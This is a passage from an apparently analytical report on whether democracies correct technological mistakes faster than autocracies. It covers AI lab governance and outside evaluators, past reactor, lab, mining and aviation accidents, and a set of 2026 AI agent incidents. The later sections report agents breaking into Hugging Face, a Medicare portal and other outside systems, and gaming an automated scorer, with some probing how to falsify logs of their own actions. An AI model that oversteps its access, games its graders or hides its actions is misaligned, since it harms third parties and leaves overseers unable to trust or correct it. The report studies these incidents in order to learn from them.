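Amodei accepts much of this, and wants limits on the state as well as on companies like his own. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* names AI companies as one possible source of a dangerous concentration of power. His later policy proposals would let the government block a model, but only over hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. He also asks for protection against political favouritism, and for rules that make autonomous weapons subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers.

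The narrow scope would make it harder for a president to punish a company for its politics. It would also leave out many accidents. A model that gave millions of patients slightly worse advice would fall outside all four categories, and some other regulator would have to deal with it.

*Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to supervise the automated institutions they are supposed to check. A committee with a few dozen staff could then read as much as a company with thousands of AI agents can write. But the committee would probably have to rent its AI from one of the companies it was supervising.

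Some companies have tried to build a check into their own structure. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees could replace directors who ignored a known danger, but they could do much less about one that managers had not noticed or had not told them about.

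OpenAI's experience suggests that such a structure can fail under pressure. In November 2023 its board, which belonged to a non-profit organisation and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. The directors had the formal power, but the employees had more leverage. Employees could use that leverage to keep a reckless leader in place or to restrain one. They would not have it in a laboratory that ran mainly on AI.

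### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers get company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

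These terms are better than the earlier ones, which gave Anthropic the right to veto the October review and to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. Anthropic did not use the veto. How much of the missing evidence the new categories would have preserved depends on how broadly the company interprets them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the whole approach. He grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks companies should not police themselves, least of all one that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He expects evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that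 failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

Money is a large part of Karpf's argument. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside those employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of the jobs. If the evaluator is paid the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic.

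In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom also have desks in the shared research centre where METR works. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and all five companies have given it free use of their models, though it took no payment for the November assessment.

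METR's record so far does not look like capture. It criticised Anthropic's reports in May, October and November, and the company's preparations to give METR access were enough to uncover a break-in the company had overlooked. METR's work also reaches elected politicians. Its president, Chris Painter, gave evidence in September to a subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley, at a hearing on attacks by rogue agents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

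Karpf and Gyges have a stronger argument about authority. METR can say that a model is dangerous, but it cannot delay the model's release. Amodei wants the law to require outside testing, so he and Karpf disagree mainly about who should write the rules, and less about whether the state should be involved. Karpf suspects that Anthropic's preferred rules would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does, while leaving Anthropic free to revise its own promises when they became inconvenient.

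### Several laboratories instead of one

If no company wins outright, rival companies can still act as a check on one another. Unhappy engineers can leave for a competitor, customers can switch, and experts elsewhere can examine a model and point out its flaws. The government also has another supplier if it needs to shut one laboratory down.

Having several rival laboratories makes racing worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster, and three or four companies only a few weeks apart have little room for caution. A single national project would avoid that problem within the United States but would remove the rivals who might expose its mistakes. Nobody has found a number of laboratories that would prevent both a race and a concentration of power.

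Letting more people inspect the strongest models may be easier than getting more companies to build them. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. An auditor or a court with access to a model can look for faults without training a competing one, though each new user also gives thieves another way to gain access.

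Congress could do something similar with the redacted evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. If legislators read the full METR report in confidence, they would learn how fast the company was moving and why without revealing this to rival developers, so Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would not apply to legislators.

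## What accidents in other technologies show

Rice expects a democracy to find and fix a mistake sooner than China would, and Drexel and Kelley expect China to make more mistakes. Older technologies offer a partial test of both claims, since democracies and dictatorships have run reactors, mines, airlines and germ laboratories for decades. Openness might make accidents rarer if people expose faults before they do harm, and less severe if people hear about the harm in time to avoid it. In the best-known cases, the evidence that openness limits harm is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents.

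### Three reactors

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* blames Chernobyl on a flawed design and operators' mistakes, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". Soviet engineers had found one of the worst flaws more than two years before the explosion. An emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power in the lower part of the reactor. Operators shut a reactor down by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction. In the Soviet RBMK design, a length of graphite hung below most of the rods. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction there could speed up.

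The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the UN's nuclear agency, says that engineers first identified the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, published by the power station, adds that tests that December found it in Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but never did. The plants also didn't adopt the operating instructions he recommended, because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. So the first step of error correction worked, the second worked only partly, because the news reached the plants but not the instructions that operators followed, and the third failed. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had no strong, independent regulator to insist on a repair.

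On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators had made the same mistake, but that reactor was running at only nine percent of full power, so no damage followed. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that operators needed new instructions. The company had still not sent them when the Three Mile Island accident happened. No reporter knew about Dunn's memo, so the free press could not publicize his warning.

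Three Mile Island did far less harm than Chernobyl mainly because a thick containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had no equivalent. American regulators required such a building before a reactor could operate, so safety requirements set in advance did more to protect Pennsylvania than openness did.

Openness mattered more once the accidents had begun. A local radio station reported trouble at Three Mile Island within about four and a half hours. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat. They told the Soviet public nothing for almost three days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Meanwhile, many children drank contaminated milk. By 2005, UN scientists had counted more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people in the region who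 were under 18 when the accident happened, and they attributed a substantial share to the milk. An early warning could have prevented many of these cases at almost no cost.

After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government was partly frank about the reactor's flaws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, analysts who read the government's report in August 1986 said it acknowledged that the reactor could produce a sudden burst of power if steam bubbles formed in the core. But at a meeting in Vienna that month, Soviet experts left out the flaw in the control rods and put most of the blame on the operators. They accused the operators of breaking a rule against running the reactor continuously at low power, but no such rule existed. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod flaw in 1987, after Western analysts had raised the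 possibility. By then, engineers were modifying the rods and the fuel in the remaining reactors, and none has had a comparable accident since. A secretive government can therefore remove the cause of an accident while misleading outsiders about it.

The United States published its lessons from Three Mile Island. A presidential commission reported within seven months, the industry founded an institute to share operating experience, and operators got better training. Soviet engineers could have read these lessons, but the IAEA concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on them. This is a reason to doubt that Chinese companies would learn from American AI accidents, since people don't act on a published lesson if they think it doesn't apply to them.

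Japan had elections and a free press, but its institutions failed to prevent the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant when a tsunami struck on 11 March 2011. The plant was designed for a wave of 5.7 metres, and in 2008 its owner, TEPCO, had calculated that one of up to 15.7 metres was possible. TEPCO doubted the result, commissioned more research and built no higher defences. It gave the regulator the figure four days before the tsunami. Parliament later appointed an independent commission, the first in its history, which concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (NAIIC, 2012). The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the third step failed for much the same reason as in the Soviet Union.

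The Japanese public also got bad information. Officials did not promptly publish computer forecasts of where the radiation would go, and some families fled into its path. TEPCO took two months to confirm that the fuel had melted down, and it admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". But the Japanese inquiries were much more thorough than the Soviet one. At least five bodies investigated, including TEPCO. Japan created a new regulator in 2012 and required every reactor to meet stricter standards before it could restart.

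### Anthrax and SARS

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme and then defected, said that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but nobody copied the note into the logbook and the next shift started the machines without a filter. By his account the staff noticed within hours, but the army did not tell the city's doctors about the anthrax. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital's records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the army's responsibility in 1992. The weapons programme continued, and some of its work moved to Kazakhstan.

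The Soviet Union had an unusual reason to lie about the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, because it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons. An ordinary laboratory accident would have been less embarrassing. But an American military laboratory took longer to notice its own mistake. For more than a decade, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation, but some of the spores were still alive. A private laboratory in Maryland discovered this in May 2015, and the Pentagon announced it within a week. The Pentagon eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody fell ill, so the delay did much less harm than the secrecy in Sverdlovsk.

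SARS shows how fast an authoritarian government can act after it stops hiding a problem. The disease appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. In early April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to Chinese broadcasters that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. The broadcasters did not report this, but Time magazine did. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to more than 300. It then quarantined thousands of people and built a hospital in about a week. By July, when the WHO declared the epidemic contained, about 770 people had died worldwide.

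Canada was more open and still missed a warning. Ontario lifted its SARS emergency in May 2003 while nurses at a Toronto hospital were warning managers about suspicious new cases. The managers reassured them, and a second outbreak followed. A public inquiry later established what had happened, and the nurses' account came out without having to be leaked abroad.

The SARS virus also escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. One researcher caught it in each of Singapore and Taiwan, and neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, two researchers caught it, seven other people fell ill, and one died. China announced the outbreak about a month after the first researcher became sick, and it punished senior officials at the institute's parent agency, so the Chinese government does not always hide accidents, even when a state laboratory is to blame.

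### Covid and the number of dead

Officials in Wuhan concealed news of Covid from Beijing, but the national government also delayed. On 14 January 2020 the health minister told provincial officials in a private teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The government waited until 20 January to confirm publicly that the disease spread between people, and it locked Wuhan down on 23 January. Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, had published the virus's genome without permission on 11 January, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day.

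Even a short delay matters when infections are doubling every few days. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in Nature (2020) that China would have had 66 percent fewer Covid-19 cases by the end of February if it had taken the same measures one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier.

The United States had several weeks' warning but used the time badly. The government's first test kits were faulty, and federal rules discouraged other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. In this case, requiring approval in advance made it harder to notice the problem. In Seattle, the researcher Helen Chu found an early case only because her team tested samples without approval. The government was also late in deciding to act. On 7 February, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than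 flu. In March, he told Woodward that he liked to play it down. The public heard Woodward's recordings of these conversations in September.

Democracies were among both the most and the least successful countries at limiting deaths during the Covid pandemic. The WHO estimates that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 930,000 more deaths than would be expected in normal years. Its estimate for India was 4.7 million, roughly ten times the official count of Covid deaths, and the Indian government rejected it. The estimate for Russia, which has less than half the American population, was more than a million. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had fewer deaths than expected.

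Whether democracy helped on average depends heavily on the data:

- Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo, in *Curse of Democracy* (2021), used countries' reported Covid deaths in 2020 and concluded that democracy caused more of them. They thought democracies had acted about as quickly as other countries but with weaker and narrower measures.
- Vageesh Jain and colleagues (2022) used estimates of excess deaths in 78 countries and found fewer in the more democratic ones.
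- A large research group published a study of 177 countries and territories in The Lancet (2022). After allowing for age and other differences, it found no clear link between democracy and infection or death rates. Trust mattered more. If people everywhere had trusted one another as much as Danes do, the group estimated, the world might have had 40 percent fewer infections, assuming that trust was the cause.

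The first result is the least reliable, because a government that hides deaths looks successful in official figures. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2022) found that the gap between official Covid deaths and excess deaths was larger in autocracies. Excess deaths are harder to fake, but researchers can calculate them directly only where the state records and publishes all deaths. For the most secretive countries, they must either guess the figures or leave the country out of the sample.

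The result also depends on the period a study covers. China would have looked like an almost complete success in a study that ended in 2021, because it had very few Covid deaths until it abandoned its restrictions in December 2022. China then reported about 80,000 deaths in hospitals over two months. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used obituaries from Chinese universities and data on internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the same period, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million.

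### Chinese mines and factories

Workplace accidents are common enough to study statistically. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2008 to 2013. Companies with a top executive who had held a high government post had two to three times as many deaths per worker as the others.

Inspectors seem to have left connected companies alone. Fisman and Wang found no public report of a major safety audit at any of them, compared with a rate of just under five percent at similar unconnected companies. The protection ended when workers died. Connected companies' share prices then fell by as much as nine percent relative to others within 30 trading days, and the well-connected executives tended to leave. Companies do not acquire connections at random, so the study cannot prove that connections caused the deaths.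 But the death rate changed within the same company as such executives came and went, which makes it less likely that connected companies just did more dangerous work.

China tried to correct the problem. From 2004 the central government gave each province a yearly "death ceiling" for accidents, and by mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted a "no safety, no promotion" policy for officials who exceeded it. Fisman and Wang found that these policies were associated with lower death rates, mostly at politically connected companies. An authoritarian government can evidently make officials care about safety without elections or a free press by tying their careers to it.

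It also gives them a reason to lie. In an interview, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (American Economic Association, 2017), Fisman discusses a later study of the programme, in which he and Wang found that provinces reported totals just under their ceilings far more often than totals just over them. True totals would not cluster this way. Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, found that reported casualties fell by 33.8 percent and reported accidents by 29.4 percent after the ceilings were introduced. The whole decline came from industries in which officials could not monitor one another's reports. If workplaces had become safer, the figures should have improved in the other industries too.

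*Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) collects 180 cases of concealed mining accidents. Mine owners and local officials did most of the hiding, and victims' families sometimes took part. After an explosion killed 36 miners in July 2005, the owner moved 17 of the bodies to Inner Mongolia with county leaders' approval. After another explosion killed 35 people in July 2008, mine officials paid journalists 2.6 million yuan to keep quiet, and the public did not hear of the explosion for 85 days. China made concealing an accident a crime in 2006, but Yang and colleagues found that courts rarely impose the penalties.

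Even so, Chinese mines have become much safer. Officially reported deaths per million tons of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. Even if officials had reported every death in 2001 and hidden four out of five in 2019, the true rate would still have fallen by about 90 percent. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost impossible that the figures hide a lack of real progress. Economic growth and a changing labour market helped, but Wright thinks state policy was central to the speed of the improvement.

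China's coal mines had about five deaths per million tons in the 1990s, ten times India's rate, according to figures in The Conversation. By 2013 China's rate had fallen to 0.3, below India's 1990s rate. India mines much more of its coal from open pits, which are safer than underground mines, so its early advantage may have come more from geology than from democracy.

American mining companies have also deceived inspectors. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men in April 2010. Federal investigators found that the owner, Massey Energy, had kept two sets of records and left hazards out of the set it showed inspectors. A court sentenced the chief executive, Don Blankenship, to a year in prison for conspiring to break safety rules. His public punishment may deter others, but inspectors had visited the mine many times before the explosion and had not closed it.

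### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the 737 MAX is one of the best examples for people who think authoritarian governments stop dangerous things sooner. A Lion Air jet crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it the next day.

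The United States had also missed a much longer opportunity to ground the planes. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on a notice reminding pilots how to respond. The agency had the information and the legal power to act, so the third step failed.

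But Australia, Britain, India and the European Union grounded the plane too, on 12 March. They did not have to worry about the company that made it, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of its safety certification. China even stood to gain, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. This suggests that a government is slow to halt its own industry's products. An equivalent test for China would be an accident involving a Chinese aircraft or AI model.

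Americans eventually found out what had gone wrong. Congressional investigators published Boeing's internal messages, and a law passed in December 2020 tightened the FAA's oversight of manufacturers. But the correction was incomplete, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This time the FAA grounded the affected planes the next day.

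China is less open about its own crashes. In March 2022 a China Eastern 737, an older model without MCAS, dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. In 2025 the Chinese regulator refused to release a progress report on the investigation, saying it could endanger national security and social stability. Yet the crash was the first fatal one involving a Chinese passenger jet in almost 12 years. Chinese aviation was dangerous in the early 1990s and improved with foreign help, including from the FAA and Boeing. Many of the usual Chinese obstacles to correcting errors are weaker in aviation, because no local official can hide an airliner crash for long and international rules set detailed safety standards.

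### Comparing many countries

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn tried to avoid hand-picked cases by comparing deaths from earthquakes, floods, storms and similar events in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Countries that were more democratic or had better institutions also had fewer deaths. Income had a large effect. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have about 760 fewer deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000.

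Later work makes the link look weaker. Across 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008, year-to-year changes in income and institutions had no direct effect on how many people died once a flood occurred. They affected the death toll only by making floods rarer or less intense. This is nearly the reverse of the evidence from reactors, where openness did more to limit the harm than to prevent the accident. Anna Persson and Marina Povitkina (2017) found that democracy reduced the number of disaster victims only in countries whose institutions worked well, so it may not make a country any safer if its inspectors are corrupt.

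Other evidence supports Sen's point about rulers' incentives. In autocracies where the ruler needs only a small group's support, the number of deaths in a disaster has little visible effect on protests or on whether the ruler stays in power. Some autocrats try to prevent deaths anyway, as the death ceilings show.

None of this work can separate democracy from wealth very well. Most long-standing democracies are rich, and rich countries can afford strong buildings, good hospitals and well-paid inspectors. Statisticians can adjust for income, but few rich autocracies or poor democracies have good records, so a handful of unusual countries can determine the result. Earthquakes are also a poor stand-in for technological accidents, because governments don't cause earthquakes or decide whether to permit them.

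False reporting by authoritarian governments probably hides part of any safety advantage that democracies have. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam and dozens of others collapsed in the Chinese province of Henan. The official toll was about 26,000 drowned, and some estimates that include later deaths from hunger and disease exceed 150,000. The government kept the disaster largely secret for years. Without it, accident data would lack one of the deadliest technological accidents in history, and nobody knows how many smaller ones are still missing. Secrecy also makes examples of failure easier to find in democracies, where inquiries publish evidence such as ignored memos.

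The worst accidents are very rare. Only two nuclear accidents have received the highest rating on the international scale, Chernobyl in the authoritarian Soviet Union and Fukushima in democratic Japan. One more could reverse any conclusion about which kind of government is safer. China now runs nearly 60 power reactors and has reported no serious accident at any of them, which may reflect good regulation, new designs, luck or some mixture.

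### Secrecy inside American nuclear forces

Democratic governments also run organisations that outsiders cannot see into. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of their accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow also thought managers under pressure to keep production going tend to blame the operators and leave the system unchanged.

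The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose them as a hard test because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. The opposing theory held that such an organisation could become extremely reliable by training constantly and learning from its mistakes. Sagan expected the evidence to favour the opposing theory, but he found a long series of near misses, many of which the armed forces had not properly investigated.

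Pressure to be ready caused some of these failures. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana hurried their new missiles into service and bypassed safeguards against an unauthorised launch. Officers whose careers depended on a good safety record had little reason to report such problems, and secrecy kept other units and the public from learning of them. The second step of error correction therefore failed inside a democracy, for reasons that also existed in the Soviet Union.

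Simulated attacks twice caused false alarms in American missile warning systems. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. The 1962 alarm stayed secret for many years. Reporters learned of the 1979 alarm almost at once, two senators investigated the warning system, and the Air Force built a separate test site so that simulated attacks could no longer appear on the live screens.

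## What AI incidents in the United States and China show

In 2026, AI agents belonging to several companies got into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. None of the known incidents did large harm, so none counts as a serious AI accident, though any of them could prove to be an early warning of one. They allow a first direct test of Rice's claim on AI, because there is now some record, mostly American, of how quickly people noticed the mistakes and whom they told.

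### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, intruders broke into part of its live systems and took internal data and credentials. The company detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. The company did not yet know which model the agents ran on.

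The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had meant each agent to work alone without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to how the automated scorer worked in order to get a passing score anyway. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this went beyond the task.

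About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Hardly anyone outside the company could have known that the model existed.

People inside OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
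- On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to a test run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, tightened its restrictions and restarted the tests on 7 July.
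- On 17 July, four days after the attack had ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation. The next day, staff connected the agents with the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, a criticism that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also made. Somebody saw the agents communicating in May, and the on-call staff knew in June but let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The engineer's warning at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island was handled in much the same way.

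In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true but left out how late the discovery was. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had not noticed the activity until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been told.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack and disclosed it publicly only a day later. It may have had little choice, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

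When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. A safeguard against misuse therefore hindered the investigation of an accident. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because Z.ai had published the model's weights, they could run it on their own computers, and it helped them understand what the American agents had done.

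### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days in July and August. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked about gaps in the data, and the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. As usual, METR took no payment but had free use of the company's models, this time worth roughly $400,000.

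The investigation covered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Several subjects were out of scope:

- the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, from May onwards
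- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well it had investigated the incident
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems

These limits matter a great deal for error correction. The public has a fairly independent account of what the agents did, but it relies solely on OpenAI for what the staff knew in May and June and why they did not stop the tests.

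OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It let them publish at most 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained over 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. The investigators admit that, while writing, they considered that a report companies found too painful might discourage them from inviting outside investigators again, but they stand by their findings.

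Another weakness was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to go through most of the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. The same model had powered about five percent of the attackers. The investigators found errors and overly charitable descriptions of the agents' conduct in its output, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

Even so, METR corrected OpenAI on an important point. OpenAI's preliminary statement in July had said that the models were trying to obtain the test solutions from Hugging Face. METR found that the agents seemed more focused on learning how the scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. Some had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about seven percent of the transcripts contained small experiments of this kind. OpenAI could have addressed simple answer theft by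 hiding the answers better, but agents that try to deceive their graders are a more general problem and make future incidents harder to notice.

### The Medicare portal

The clearest case of an American company reporting a break-in that the victim had missed involved OpenAI, though the report was very slow to come. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

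Much of the timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, about four weeks later and 83 days after the breach. By then it had published its report on the Hugging Face attack.

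The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. Before then, government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long, but his government had added another two weeks of delay, some of which it spent confirming what had happened.

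ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Albanese as dating the breach to 18 July. But the tabled documents date it to 19 June, and Coker also puts it in June.

Australia's security agencies had not detected the break-in, so Australians might never have found out if OpenAI had said nothing. Hugging Face would have known about its attack anyway. The email is therefore better evidence of candour than the July announcement, despite the delay.

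The government closed the portal and opened an inquiry, which would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agents might have compromised three other government systems. Australians will want someone held accountable, but a company that expects prosecution has less reason to report a break-in that nobody else has noticed.

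### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a German wiki

Anthropic disclosed the first of four incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted other companies to review their own records. In all four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

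In its own assessment in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate incident involving Claude.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The incidents are hard to blame on one careless company, because they involved four of the leading American laboratories.

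Outside researchers uncovered another OpenAI case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a team led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Someone had since deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

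The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. It published them on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A few researchers with no legal powers had got OpenAI to change its disclosure policy in 12 days, but the policy remains voluntary. Fortune (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events.

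### Tencent and the Chinese research

Tencent appears to have become the first major Chinese company to make an acknowledgement of this kind, in October. *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives both sides' accounts. On 14 October, an AI safety research group called Swarmchasers said that "rogue" agents on computers it linked to Tencent Cloud had tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The group said it had recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October.

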